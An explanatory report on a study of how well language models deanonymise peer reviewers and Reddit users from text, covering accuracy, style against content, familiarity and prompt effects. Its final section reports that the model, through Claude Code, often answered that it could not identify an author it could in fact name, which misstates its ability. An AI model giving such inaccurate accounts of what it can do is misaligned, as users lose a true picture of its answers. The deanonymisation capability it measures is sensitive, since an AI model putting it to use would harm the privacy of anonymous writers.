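Desai and colleagues tested the ability on a much larger scale in autumn 2026. Their main collection was 15,136 reviews written for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) uses an easier task, in which the user already has a few possible authors in mind for a paper.

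The models couldn't have memorised the ICML reviews, and a habit of naming famous researchers couldn't have produced so many right answers. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so always giving the same name would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. The models may still have inferred the reviewers from the subject. The researchers' ethics approval didn't cover testing this on the reviews, so they tested it on other texts.

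Opus 5.5 named a published paper's reviewer in 2.0% of cases when given the paper's title and abstract, compared with 28.4% when it read the review itself. The paper's topic therefore explains very little of its success with reviews. Topic explains much more of its success at naming a paper's authors. In a test on 34 new papers, Opus named at least one author for 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

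A review also contains its writer's opinions and citations, so style doesn't explain the whole gap between 2.0% and 28.4%. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. To reduce the role of style, Desai and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts in less recognisable prose while keeping the content. Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on a set of private reviews by six people, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. By this measure, wording accounted for about three fifths of its success with the private reviews and a tenth of its success with papers. The split is rough, because rewriting can remove small details and leave some habits of style. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, suggests shuffling sentences and masking names as well, which would help to separate style from content.

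The models' explanations can't show whether they recognised a writer or guessed. Piper found Claude's reasons for naming her "absolute nonsense", such as a claim that a film she had reviewed was a favourite of her social circle. Desai and colleagues had Gemini use web searches to check 5,414 factual claims from the explanations of four models, including its own, and it judged 96% supported. But a claim about a reviewer may be true and still have played no part in producing the reviewer's name.

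Familiarity with a writer strongly predicted success. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 the names of the ICML reviewers and asked it to rate how well it knew each one from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. In a separate test, it tried five times to name the user who wrote each Reddit comment. It was right all five times for 93% of comments by the most familiar users and 0.4% of those by unfamiliar ones. Random guessing wouldn't be so consistent, and repeating one name couldn't give the right answer for 39 different users.

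More reasoning helped most with accounts that were only slightly familiar to the model. For 19 such accounts, Fable's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 44% at the highest, while for very familiar accounts it stayed at about 90%. Reasoning has a similar effect on questions about obscure facts. The pattern is consistent with the model recalling a writer only after some reasoning, though extra reasoning could also help it combine clues.

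The study doesn't report which wrong names came up most often, so it doesn't show how often a particular person, such as Piper, was wrongly named. On the public texts, Fable was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%, which it did for a quarter of its answers. Those more confident answers are much better evidence than a name the model gives because it has to.

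### When the model must name somebody

In one part of the study, Desai and colleagues compared two prompts for Fable 5.2. With the short prompt, they asked who had written the text. With the longer one, they asked for the model's best answer, even when it was unsure, and for a list of evidence. They used both prompts on 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, through the developers' interface and through Claude Code.

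| Texts and access | Names given, short → long prompt | Right names, short → long prompt | Extra right names per extra name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, developers' interface | 294 → 442 | 128 → 134 | 6 of 148 (4%) |
| Reddit, developers' interface | 296 → 480 | 157 → 181 | 24 of 184 (13%) |
| Reviews, Claude Code | 64 → 184 | 47 → 97 | 50 of 120 (42%) |
| Reddit, Claude Code | 34 → 291 | 22 → 145 | 123 of 257 (48%) |

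Through the developers' interface, the model named somebody for more than half of the texts with the short prompt, and the longer prompt added mostly wrong names. Through Claude Code, the model refused far more often with the short prompt, most often saying that a wrong name could harm somebody, and the longer prompt added many right names.

The response threshold explains much of this difference. In Claude Code, the model withheld names it could often get right, so "I can't identify the author" was weak evidence of ignorance. Through the developers' interface, it had already given most of the names it could get right, and when told to guess, it mostly produced guesses. The longer prompt also made the model set out its evidence, which may have helped it find some of the names.
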